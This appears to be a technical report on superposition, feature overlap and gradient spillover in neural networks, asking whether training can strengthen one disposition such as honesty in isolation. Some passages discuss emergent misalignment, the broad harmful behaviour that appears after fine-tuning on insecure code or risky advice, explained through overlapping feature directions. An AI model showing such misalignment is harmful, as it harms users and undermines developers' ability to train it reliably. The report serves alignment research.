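# Superposition and feature interference as obstacles to strengthening one AI disposition in isolation

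## Features, superposition and dispositions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own state, that a neural network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". In superposition, a layer stores features along overlapping directions, which lets it hold more features than it has dimensions. Later layers can still read each feature, but the overlap causes interference, meaning that the presence of one feature shifts the reading of others.

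Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, proposed superposition to explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Superposition could also make it harder for developers to strengthen one tendency in a language model, such as honesty or caution, without shifting the others. If the features behind two tendencies share directions, training aimed at one may change both.

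### Activations, readouts and training steps

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model's state at each token is a list of $m$ numbers, called its activations. This list is a point in $m$-dimensional space, where $m$ is in the thousands for large models. Most work on superposition assumes that each feature has a direction in this space, its feature direction, and that the activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

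There is no agreed definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the last definition in mind but did not insist on it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead require that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human would recognise it. Honesty might therefore be one feature under one definition and several under another.

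To read a feature, a later layer (or a researcher) takes the dot product of the activations with a readout direction, often the feature direction itself. Write $h$ for the activations, $w_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $f_i$ for the feature's strength. The readout is then

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

$w_i \cdot w_j$ is the overlap of the two directions, measured by their cosine similarity, which is 0 if they are orthogonal, 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. With no overlap, the sum is zero and the readout is exact. Otherwise, every other active feature adds to the readout in proportion to its overlap. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, so a layer with more than $m$ features must have some overlap.

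How the model processes its activations depends on its weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. Training changes the weights in small gradient steps. In each step, the training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples, computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that has already been through its main training, usually with a smaller set of examples that show some desired behaviour. The program computes each shift from those examples alone, so it doesn't detect how the shift affects behaviour elsewhere unless the developers add a test or a penalty for it.

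Spillover is a change in one feature or behaviour caused by a training step aimed at another. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), a study of networks that learn tasks in sequence, describes the risk that an update strengthening one direction will accidentally perturb another. The question is whether training can strengthen one disposition, such as honesty, while leaving the others roughly unchanged.

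Whether one disposition can be strengthened in isolation depends partly on why feature directions overlap. Accidental overlap exists only because the layer has too few dimensions, and it can join features with nothing in common. A wider layer would reduce it. Learned overlap reflects related meaning, or features that often occur together in the training data, and could persist even in a network with dimensions to spare. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between incidental and structural interference. It illustrates structural interference with a network in which the gestures of a hand game interfere with each other, and so do the sides of a coin, but the gestures don't interfere with the sides of the coin.

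### The toy model

The current form of the superposition idea comes from an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so they made up their own. Each input to their small network is a list $f$ of invented feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

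$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is one feature's direction. Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ reads out every feature at once, $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error $\sum_i I_i (f_i - f'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance the experimenters assigned to feature $i$.

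How the network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, spread out as a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

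Elhage and colleagues traced the difference to two competing terms in the error. Representing a feature reduces the error, while overlap with another feature increases it. Without the ReLU, the error from overlap between a pair grows with $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ and always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. With the ReLU, on an input where only feature $i$ is fully active, the error added to feature $j$ is $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$. A negative overlap now adds no error, because the ReLU sets the false reading to zero, and a negative offset $b_j$ can do the same for a small positive overlap. As features become sparser, inputs with just one active feature account for more of the error, so overlap does less harm.

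In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have an overlap of 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and have an overlap of −0.81. If feature 1 fires alone at strength 1, the raw readouts of the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readouts. An offset of −0.31 would remove the remaining false ones but would also reduce the true one to 0.69. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 both fire at strength 1, the raw readout of feature 1 is 1.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses this case to introduce interference.

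A smaller case can be solved exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, put two features into a single dimension. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and absent (0) otherwise. The features point in opposite directions, so $W = [1, -1]$ and $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder estimates feature 1 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and feature 2 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

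| Features present | $h$ | What the decoder returns | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | neither | $(1-p)^2$ |
| feature 1 only | 1 | feature 1 only | $p(1-p)$ |
| feature 2 only | −1 | feature 2 only | $p(1-p)$ |
| both | 0 | neither | $p^2$ |

The decoder errs only when both features fire, and then it misses both, so its expected squared error is $2p^2$. Giving the whole dimension to feature 1 and always reporting feature 2 as absent would give an error of $p$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and for rare features the error is many times smaller. At $p = 0.01$, it is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without.

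The ReLU is essential here too. Shi and colleagues measure each reading by $R^2$, the share of a feature's variation that the reading accounts for. For the ReLU decoder this is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. For the best linear reading it is one half, no matter how rare the features are, because a linear reading of feature 1 has to treat the presence of feature 2 as a large negative amount of feature 1. So the same two directions, with the most negative overlap possible, interfere badly under a linear reading and hardly at all under the ReLU decoder. Judging the damage therefore requires knowing how often the two features fire together and what the next layer does with the result, as well as how much they overlap.

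These findings hold for small networks with synthetic, independent features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The standard example, from an image model, fires for both cats and cars. Superposition would produce such neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a layer with no more features than neurons can also have them if the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

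Suppose a network has two features and two neurons, with each feature on its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45° points feature 1 along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and feature 2 along $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the overlap between the directions is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so a readout along either direction returns only that direction's feature. With two features in two dimensions, there is no superposition. Changing a single neuron would disturb both features, while changing the activations along one feature direction would disturb only that feature.

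Polysemantic neurons may have causes other than superposition. Bereska and Gavves list redundancy from noise during training, and Shi and colleagues describe work in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron even though the layer had room for all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone cannot confirm.

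Recent work has weakened that evidence further. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons, including some Cammarata had helped discover. When Cammarata retrained the old image model with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also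 find one dominant role for most neurons, though they grant that some are genuinely polysemantic.

In Cammarata's alternative account, a neuron starts by representing one concept and then comes to represent related ones, as when a neuron for "diy" begins to fire on "do it yourself". If this is right, much of the overlap inside networks is between concepts with related meanings, and learned overlap would be a bigger worry than accidental overlap.

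Accidental overlap would remain even if every neuron had a single clear function. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the state that passes from layer to layer. A typical language model has several times more neurons in each layer than this state has dimensions, so the neurons' vectors cannot all be orthogonal.

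### Sparse autoencoders

Since neurons looked unreliable as units, researchers turned to estimating feature directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that does this by converting the activations $h$ into a long list of coefficients, $z = \sigma(Uh + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar function, and then rebuilding the activations as $\hat{h} = Dz + c$. It is trained to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most of the coefficients at zero for any given input. The columns of $D$ form a dictionary of directions, so that each activation vector becomes a sum of a few entries. Each entry is called a dictionary feature, or latent. The dictionary needs more entries than the layer has dimensions to hold all the layer's features in superposition. One dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million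 are in use. Researchers usually name an entry after the texts that activate it, but the name does not guarantee that the model uses such a feature. A dictionary can also split one feature across several entries.

### Dispositions and selectable units

A disposition, such as honesty or deceptiveness, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. A feature has a value at a particular layer on a particular token, but a disposition shows only in a pattern of behaviour and has to be measured across many situations.

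Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, measured traits such as empathy and impulsiveness in 25 models. They wrote roughly 2,300 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two opposed actions, and recorded which one the model recommended in its own words. Asking the models about themselves worked poorly, because models that agreed one should think before acting often recommended the impulsive choice.

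Dispositions also depend on the prompt. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models on value alignment, each under five different persona instructions, and found that the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for the other 21%. The model's share suggests that models have dispositions of their own, but experiments on training have to control the prompt carefully so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a persona for an effect of training.

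A disposition may not have its own feature. When a model tells a user that a business plan is weak, it may draw on one feature for the plan's flaws and another for what the user hopes to hear. A flattering model could use both of those features just as well. The idea that a disposition corresponds to one feature, or to a small and stable set of them, is a hypothesis, and some tests of it are much stronger than others. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. A claim near the bottom is that a decoder can read a property from the activations, as when a direction is known only to separate honest from dishonest answers. This is weak evidence that the model uses the property, because many properties can be decoded even from networks with random weights. A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected mechanism. The top level requires an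 account that correctly predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build it.

Training can strengthen a disposition in isolation only if the disposition is a selectable unit, meaning a component whose strength training can change while leaving the others about as they were. The term borrows from evolution. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that gradient descent selects among circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a computation, much as natural selection works on its units. It ends up treating the boundaries of those units as the hard problem. Dispositions raise the same difficulty. A single feature may fail to be selectable because its direction overlaps too much with its neighbours, while a disposition that rests on hundreds of features may still be selectable, as long as training moves those features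 together and moves little else.

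## How much feature directions overlap, and why

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, geometry sets a minimum on how much their directions overlap. Take $d$ features with directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$ of length 1 in a layer of $m$ dimensions, where $d$ is larger than $m$. Shi and colleagues give two bounds. One concerns the total squared overlap:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

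The sum counts each pair twice, once from each side. The other, the Welch bound, concerns the largest overlap between any two directions:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

The proof of the first uses the $d \times d$ matrix $G = W^{\top}W$, whose entries are the overlaps. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal of $G$ sums to $d$. For any square matrix, the diagonal has the same sum as the eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along certain directions. Since all the feature directions lie in $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ eigenvalues of $G$ differ from zero. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at least $m(d/m)^2 = d^2/m$. Because $G$ is symmetric, its squared entries have the same sum as its squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the $d$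 ones on the diagonal leaves at least $d(d-m)/m$ for the squared entries off the diagonal. The Welch bound follows because the largest of these $d(d-1)$ squared overlaps cannot be smaller than their average.

Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B has $m = 2{,}304$. For that width, the bounds come to:

| Number of features | Smallest possible value of the largest overlap | Smallest possible sum of squared overlaps for an average feature |
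|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.019 | 6.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 433 |

The last column is the total divided by $d$, or $(d-m)/m$. It grows linearly with the number of features, while the Welch bound barely changes and never exceeds $1/\sqrt{m}$, about 0.021 here.

Real feature directions may not reach the Welch bound, because reaching it requires every pair to overlap equally. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that such a set can have at most $m(m+1)/2$ members in $m$ dimensions. The limit in a plane is three, so the pentagon of five features has a largest overlap of 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61, although its squared overlaps do add up to the minimum possible total, 7.5. In high dimensions, even random placement comes close to the minimum total. With a million random directions in 2,304 dimensions, an average feature's squared overlaps with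 the others would sum to about 434, one more than the minimum. The largest overlap among all 500 billion pairs would be around 0.15.

The bound sets a minimum for the total overlap but doesn't determine how it is distributed. Putting seven features on each of 2,304 perpendicular axes gives 16,128 features, each identical to six others and orthogonal to the rest. Each feature's squared overlaps with the others then sum to 6, exactly the minimum for that number of features. But no decoder could distinguish the seven features on an axis, so training should favor many small overlaps instead. A shortage of dimensions therefore leads to many tiny overlaps, but it never forces a large one between two particular features. Even in a very crowded layer, the directions for honesty and deceptiveness could be exactly orthogonal, with the overlap falling on other pairs of features.

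Both bounds depend on $d$, and nobody knows how many features a language model has. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference. They train a sparse autoencoder, compute each dictionary feature's share of the total activation, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares. If the activation were spread evenly over 1,000 features, the result would be 1,000. In networks that had learned small algorithmic tasks, the estimate did not exceed the number of neurons, so by this measure the networks had enough neurons to represent their features without overlap.

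### How sparsity and thresholds suppress small overlaps

A sum of 6 or 433 would cause large errors if every feature were active at once. Suppose 16,384 features all vary independently and by equal amounts, and a later layer reads each one along its own direction. Shi and colleagues' formulas then give an average squared error of at least 6.1 times the feature's variance, which is worse than ignoring the activations and always guessing the feature's average value. Even the best linear readout, free to use other directions, would leave 86% of the variance unexplained.

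Sparsity reduces interference because only active features contribute to it. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps with the target have random signs, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$, or 0.09 for 20 active features in 2,304 dimensions. If all 20 overlaps were as large as the Welch bound and had the same sign, the interference would be 0.42, but random signs make this very unlikely.

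A threshold can then remove most of the remaining interference. With a typical interference of 0.09, a ReLU with an offset of −0.2 would set about 98% of the false readings to zero, while lowering a true reading of 1 to about 0.8. But if two features overlap by 0.5, one at full strength would pass the same threshold and register as 0.3 of the other. A few large overlaps can therefore matter more than thousands of tiny ones, even if the squares of the large overlaps add up to less.

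Thresholds cannot help when active features cancel each other, as the two features in one dimension did. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case with three features in a plane, 120° apart. If all three are equally active, their contributions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active.

Crowding also affects the weights. When two layers both store features in superposition, the weights between them connect unrelated features. Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe these "interference weights" in the Transformer Circuits Thread as essentially noise. The connections are real, but they raise the model's error or at best don't lower it.

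### Why co-occurring features end up close

How often features occur together largely determines which ones share space. A variation on the example of two features in one dimension shows this. Each feature is again present with probability $p$, but the two now occur together with probability $q$, which need not equal $p^2$.

With opposite directions, the expected squared error is now $2q$ instead of $2p^2$. Alternatively, the features can share one direction, with the decoder reporting the average of the two values for each. That is exact when both or neither are present. When only one is, the decoder reports 0.5 for both, and the expected error comes to $p - q$. For $p = 0.01$:

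| How often the features occur together | Error with opposite directions | Error with one shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| never ($q = 0$) | 0 | 0.01 |
| as often as chance predicts ($q = 0.0001$) | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| in nine out of ten cases ($q = 0.009$) | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The shared direction gives the lower error once $q$ exceeds $p/3$, meaning that when one feature is present, the other is present more than a third of the time.

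In Elhage and colleagues' trained toy models, correlated features became orthogonal if there were enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, their directions were as close together as possible, and with fewer still, they merged into one. Features that tended to exclude each other usually got overlapping directions, and training favored negative overlap. Such features may therefore point away from each other because they rarely occur together in the data, even if their meanings are closely related.

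*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of correlations in real text by training the same kind of toy network on word lists from Wikipedia. Each feature was the presence of one of 10,000 common words in a passage.

Much of the interference helped. The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly independent direction, and the network recovered almost nothing when it received the word alone. In real passages, the band members' surnames and related words raised the reading of "Beatles", and $R^2$ rose above 0.5. Interference improved the reading in 81% of the validation passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset limited the false reading.

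The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, which reflected how often the months occur together. January, for example, occurs with December and February more often than with August. The direction for "Christmas" lay near the one for December, so the presence of December raised the reading of "Christmas". In a passage that named all twelve months, their contributions to that reading nearly cancelled.

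In a layer with 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened as the layer grew to 800 dimensions, but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training technique that continually shrinks the weights. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights each arrangement needs. Keeping $d$ features apart and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that sum to about $d$, while exploiting the correlations can require a sum as small as $m$. Weight decay therefore favours the correlated arrangement, even in a layer wide enough to keep the features further apart.

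### Similarities that carry meaning

Some interpretability researchers have argued that superposition, as usually stated, cannot explain how dictionary features are arranged in language models. If feature directions overlapped only because the layer had too few dimensions to keep them all separate, the overlaps would be meaningless interference. Any two features could be neighbors as long as the overlaps stayed small, and a two-dimensional map of the directions would look like a random scatter.

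In maps of real dictionaries, features with related meanings form neighbourhoods. When a larger dictionary splits one feature into several, the new directions lie near each other. The days of the week lie on a circle in the right order. A general similarity among them would explain why they share a region, but not why Tuesday falls between Monday and Wednesday.

The argument also applies to a common standard for understanding a network, which is a perfect list of a layer's features with an exact description of when each one is active. A second layer could have the same features active on the same texts but with their directions placed at random. It would match the list but lose the circle of weekdays and the neighbourhoods, and later layers might rely on both. A defender of superposition who added the correlations between features to the list would be conceding that the positions carry information,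 because the full table of correlations nearly fixes the arrangement by itself. Dictionary features may even be only clusters in a space with some other organisation, as sentences about blue things and sentences about boats would both form clusters in any good map of meaning.

In the experiment on Wikipedia text, ordinary superposition produced both clusters and circles once the features had realistic correlations, so these patterns do not require a different theory. But they do mean that crowding alone (having more features than dimensions) does not explain every overlap.

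Correlations do not explain all of the overlap, however. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities to exploit. The network still arranged the cities as a map. It had learned their coordinates, because subtracting coordinates solves the task. Keeping only the directions in its representation that held the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%. The similarity between neighbouring cities' representations is part of how the network solves the task, and the network would still need it with more dimensions.

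### Overlaps that recur without an obvious link

A harder case is a large overlap between features with no apparent relation. In *Signal in the Noise*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for such pairs in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, using existing sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each. For every pair of features within a layer, they compared the overlap between the directions with the similarity in meaning between short descriptions of the features, which another language model had written.

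Most overlaps were small. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% were below 0.1. But if the directions in that 512-dimensional layer were random, about 98% of overlaps would be below 0.1, and there would almost never be one above 0.3, even among the roughly 500 million pairs in such a dictionary. Overlaps above 0.3 therefore need some explanation other than chance.

Gong and colleagues first checked that the overlaps affected behaviour. They chose 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 Small, and steered the models along other features with dissimilar meanings. This shifted the next-token predictions towards words associated with the target, and the shift grew with the overlap. The relation held after they controlled for similarity in meaning, though the effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. For each test sentence, they kept the best result over a range of steering strengths, so the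 measured effect is closer to an upper limit than a typical case.

They then collected the 459,229 pairs that appeared in both models with an overlap above 0.4 but had little similarity between their two descriptions. Two language models judged whether each pair had some less direct association, as "doctor" has with "hospital". At least one judge found a plausible link in 27.7% of the pairs. One found links in 9.5% and the other in 26.8%, so the true share is uncertain.

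A second test was easier to interpret. Gong and colleagues matched 3,800 of the high-overlap pairs with low-overlap pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. A language model asked which pair was more related chose the high-overlap one 64.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. So some of the unexplained overlap follows meaning that the short descriptions miss. For example, both judges had marked "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration or suffering as unrelated, but the researchers suggest a link of this kind, since texts about Beethoven often mention his deafness.

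Gong and colleagues conclude that these overlaps are stable and not random. There is good evidence that the overlaps are larger than crowding alone would produce, but weaker evidence that they recur because of some hidden structure in the world. Many pairs were shared, but each dictionary offers hundreds of millions of candidates, and a pair counted as shared if its descriptions were similar enough in the two models. The patterns also carried over only weakly to larger models. When Gong and colleagues began a prompt with text that activates features overlapping with locations, location words rose into the 30 most likely next tokens of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random tokens. Transfer was clearest for locations, numbers and science, and results for the other five categories (people, animals, emotions, colours and times) were mixed or absent.

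These pairs fit neither kind of overlap neatly. An overlap of 0.4 in 512 dimensions is too large for crowding alone to explain, yet most of the pairs have no known link in meaning. Some probably reflect co-occurrences in the training text that nobody has identified. Others may come from the sparse autoencoders, which only estimate the feature directions.

### What each kind of overlap predicts

Accidental and learned overlap differ in what should happen when developers widen a model or train it again from a new random start.

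The typical size of accidental overlap should fall as $1/\sqrt{m}$ as a model's width $m$ grows. Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, as predicted. At that rate, doubling the width would halve the squared overlap and cut the typical overlap by about 30%. But almost all pairs of tokens are unrelated, so the average is weak evidence of whether related tokens such as "January" and "February" also move apart.

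Greater width does not affect all features equally. In the toy model that Liu and colleagues used, the most frequent features had small overlaps, close to the theoretical minimum, while rare ones overlapped more. A disposition that rarely appears in the training data might therefore still overlap substantially with other features, even in a model wide enough to keep the average overlap low.

Learned overlap can also shrink with width, so overlap that disappears in wider models could have had either cause. In the Wikipedia experiment, the months became nearly orthogonal as the layer grew, while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly way. Weight decay can preserve such overlap, and so can a computation that depends on it, as in the map of cities. Overlap that persists as models get wider is still good evidence of a learned cause.

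Repeated training runs give a sharper test, provided that researchers compare the overlaps between feature directions rather than the directions themselves. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes applying a dictionary from one training run of a model to the activations of other runs. In Pythia, from the second block of layers onward, the dictionary did worse than a constant guess. The paper's title gives the explanation that the features match "only up to an unknown random rotation". A rotation changes every direction but preserves the angles between them, and therefore their overlaps.

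*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares feature overlaps across training runs of small networks, with ten runs for each type of data. For every two runs, the researchers correlated the overlaps of all feature pairs, so a correlation of 1 means that the same pairs overlapped to the same degree in both runs. The average correlation was about 0.17 when the input features were uncorrelated. It rose to between 0.25 and 0.47 when the features were correlated in pairs, and to between 0.80 and 0.92 when correlations ran through the whole set. Which features overlapped therefore depended largely on chance when the data had no structure, but largely on the data when it had enough.

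| | In a wider model | In a new training run | Relation to meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental overlap | shrinks, typically as $1/\sqrt{m}$ | mostly falls on different pairs | none |
| Learned overlap from co-occurrence | may shrink, but weight decay can preserve it | falls on largely the same pairs if the correlations are strong | follows co-occurrence, which often tracks meaning |
| Learned overlap from a shared computation | persists as long as the model uses that computation | should recur if the model learns the same computation | follows the quantity that the model computes |

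Features with related meanings do not always overlap positively. Honesty and deceptiveness are opposites, but texts about one often mention the other, which would favour nearby directions. If the features instead track whether a particular answer is honest or deceptive, they exclude each other and could lie in opposite directions along one axis. Training would have very different effects in these two cases, so the sign of an overlap matters as much as its size. Both also matter for the similarity that researchers have measured between features for insecure code and toxic text. That similarity is a clue to how the two might change together only if it is larger than crowding would produce.

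## What a gradient step toward one feature does to the others

The overlap between two feature directions describes how a layer stores those features. It doesn't alone determine how training affects them, because training changes the weights, and a weight change affects each input differently. This section works out the effect on other features in stages, first for a shift in the activations, then for the weights of one layer, and then for a whole network. The derivations and worked examples below without a cited source are original to this report and use only standard calculus and linear algebra.

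### A shift in the activations

Suppose a layer's activations move from $h$ to $h + a\,w_1$, where $w_1$ is the direction of a target feature and $a$ is the size of the shift. The readout of feature $j$ is $w_j \cdot h$, so it changes by

$$a\,(w_j \cdot w_1).$$

The target rises by $a$, and a feature that overlaps with it by 0.2 rises by $0.2a$.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. Its measurements in several open models suggest that the features for insecure code and toxic text have similar directions. If so, strengthening the first should also strengthen the second, an effect the paper calls gradient spillover.

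The formula holds only if activations are a sum of feature directions, later layers read each feature along the same direction that stores it, and one dictionary describes the model both before and after fine-tuning. It also leaves out thresholds. If a later layer reads an absent feature through a ReLU with an offset of −0.2, a rise of 0.2 or less has no effect on its own. But a constant shift is present on every input, so it adds to the interference from whichever other features are active and can push some readings over the threshold.

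The biggest simplification is that the activations move by the same amount on every input. Adding a steering vector does this, but a training step changes the weights, and the resulting shift depends on the input.

### A step in the weights of one layer

Take a linear layer that turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Ax$. On a training example, let $g$ be the gradient of the error with respect to $y$, meaning the direction in which a change in the output would raise the error fastest. The gradient with respect to the weights is then $g x^{\top}$, and a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\Delta A = -\eta\, g x^{\top}$. On some other input $x'$, the output changes by $\Delta A\,x' = -\eta\, g\,(x \cdot x')$. A readout along a direction $r$ therefore changes by

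$$-\eta\,(r \cdot g)\,(x \cdot x').$$

The first factor, $r \cdot g$, measures the overlap between the direction the step writes and the direction the readout picks up. The second, $x \cdot x'$, measures the overlap between the input that triggers the new behaviour and the input used to check for side effects. If either factor is zero, the step does not change the readout on that input.

For example, suppose the step aims to raise feature 1, so that $g$ points along $-w_1$. Let both inputs have length 1, and choose $\eta$ so that the target rises by exactly 1 on the training input. With an overlap of 0.2 between the two feature directions and 0.1 between the two inputs, the changes are:

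| | On the training input | On the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Target feature | 1 | 0.1 |
| Other feature | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The activation-level formula gives 0.2 for the other feature, which is correct on the training input but ten times too high on the other input.

Some layers also add a bias, a fixed vector $b$, to their output. A gradient step changes $b$ by $-\eta g$, which shifts the output by the same amount on every input, with no trigger needed. Training only a layer's biases would reproduce the activation-level formula exactly.

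The trigger overlap, measured as the cosine similarity of two inputs, depends largely on how many active features they share. If each input to a 2,304-dimensional layer has 20 active features of equal strength, two inputs that share none of them, and whose feature directions overlap only by accident, typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. If they share 10 of the 20, it is about 0.5. For two unrelated behaviours, with accidental overlap on both sides, a step's spillover would be around $0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$ of its intended effect. Over many training examples, accidental trigger overlaps partly cancel because their signs are random, while the contributions of features that all the examples share add up.

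This factor protects opposed dispositions much less. When a user asks whether a business plan is sound, a model can answer honestly or deceptively, and most of the active features will be the same either way. The trigger overlap is then close to 1, so the interference depends mostly on how much the written directions overlap.

In trained models, two weight updates can overlap much more in one factor than in the other. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a language model for tutoring. In the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions, the two updates shared 48.8% of their output-side directions, since both pushed towards the same answer options. They shared only 3.3% of their input-side directions, so they had similar effects on the output but in response to different inputs.

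Some evidence also suggests that trigger overlap governs how fine-tuning spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much of the activation for each test prompt lay within the 128 main directions of the training prompts. Afterwards, they measured how well the main directions of change on the training prompts could reconstruct the change on that test prompt. At the last token of the prompt in layer 32, a curve fitted to the first measure explained about 84% of the variation in the second, compared with 3% when they used random directions. The fit was much looser in layer 64 (26%) and when they averaged over all the tokens of a prompt (25% in layer 32). The test was also indirect, because the formula predicts the size of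 a change, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared directions.

### The tangent kernel

In a whole network, every weight that affects both behaviours can carry spillover. Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $f(x)$ for some number the network computes from input $x$, such as the readout of a feature. A gradient step on $x$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\chi\,\nabla f(x)$, where $\nabla f(x)$ lists how much each weight affects $f(x)$, and $\chi$ is how fast the error rises with $f(x)$. For a small step, the value on another input changes by about

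$$-\eta\,\chi\,K(x', x), \qquad K(x', x) = \nabla f(x') \cdot \nabla f(x).$$

$K$, the neural tangent kernel, is large when changing the same weights has a similar effect on the output for both inputs. If we train one feature and check another, the same formula holds with the gradient of the checked feature's readout in place of $\nabla f(x')$.

For a single linear layer, this inner product is the two-factor formula again. Across a network, it is a sum of such products, one for each layer and each pair of token positions. Two features can therefore be orthogonal in one layer and still affect each other through another. Contributions from different layers can also cancel, so a cosine similarity measured in one layer captures only part of the interaction. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares training examples using a compressed version of this sum, in which one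 pair of vectors stands in for each layer's gradient.

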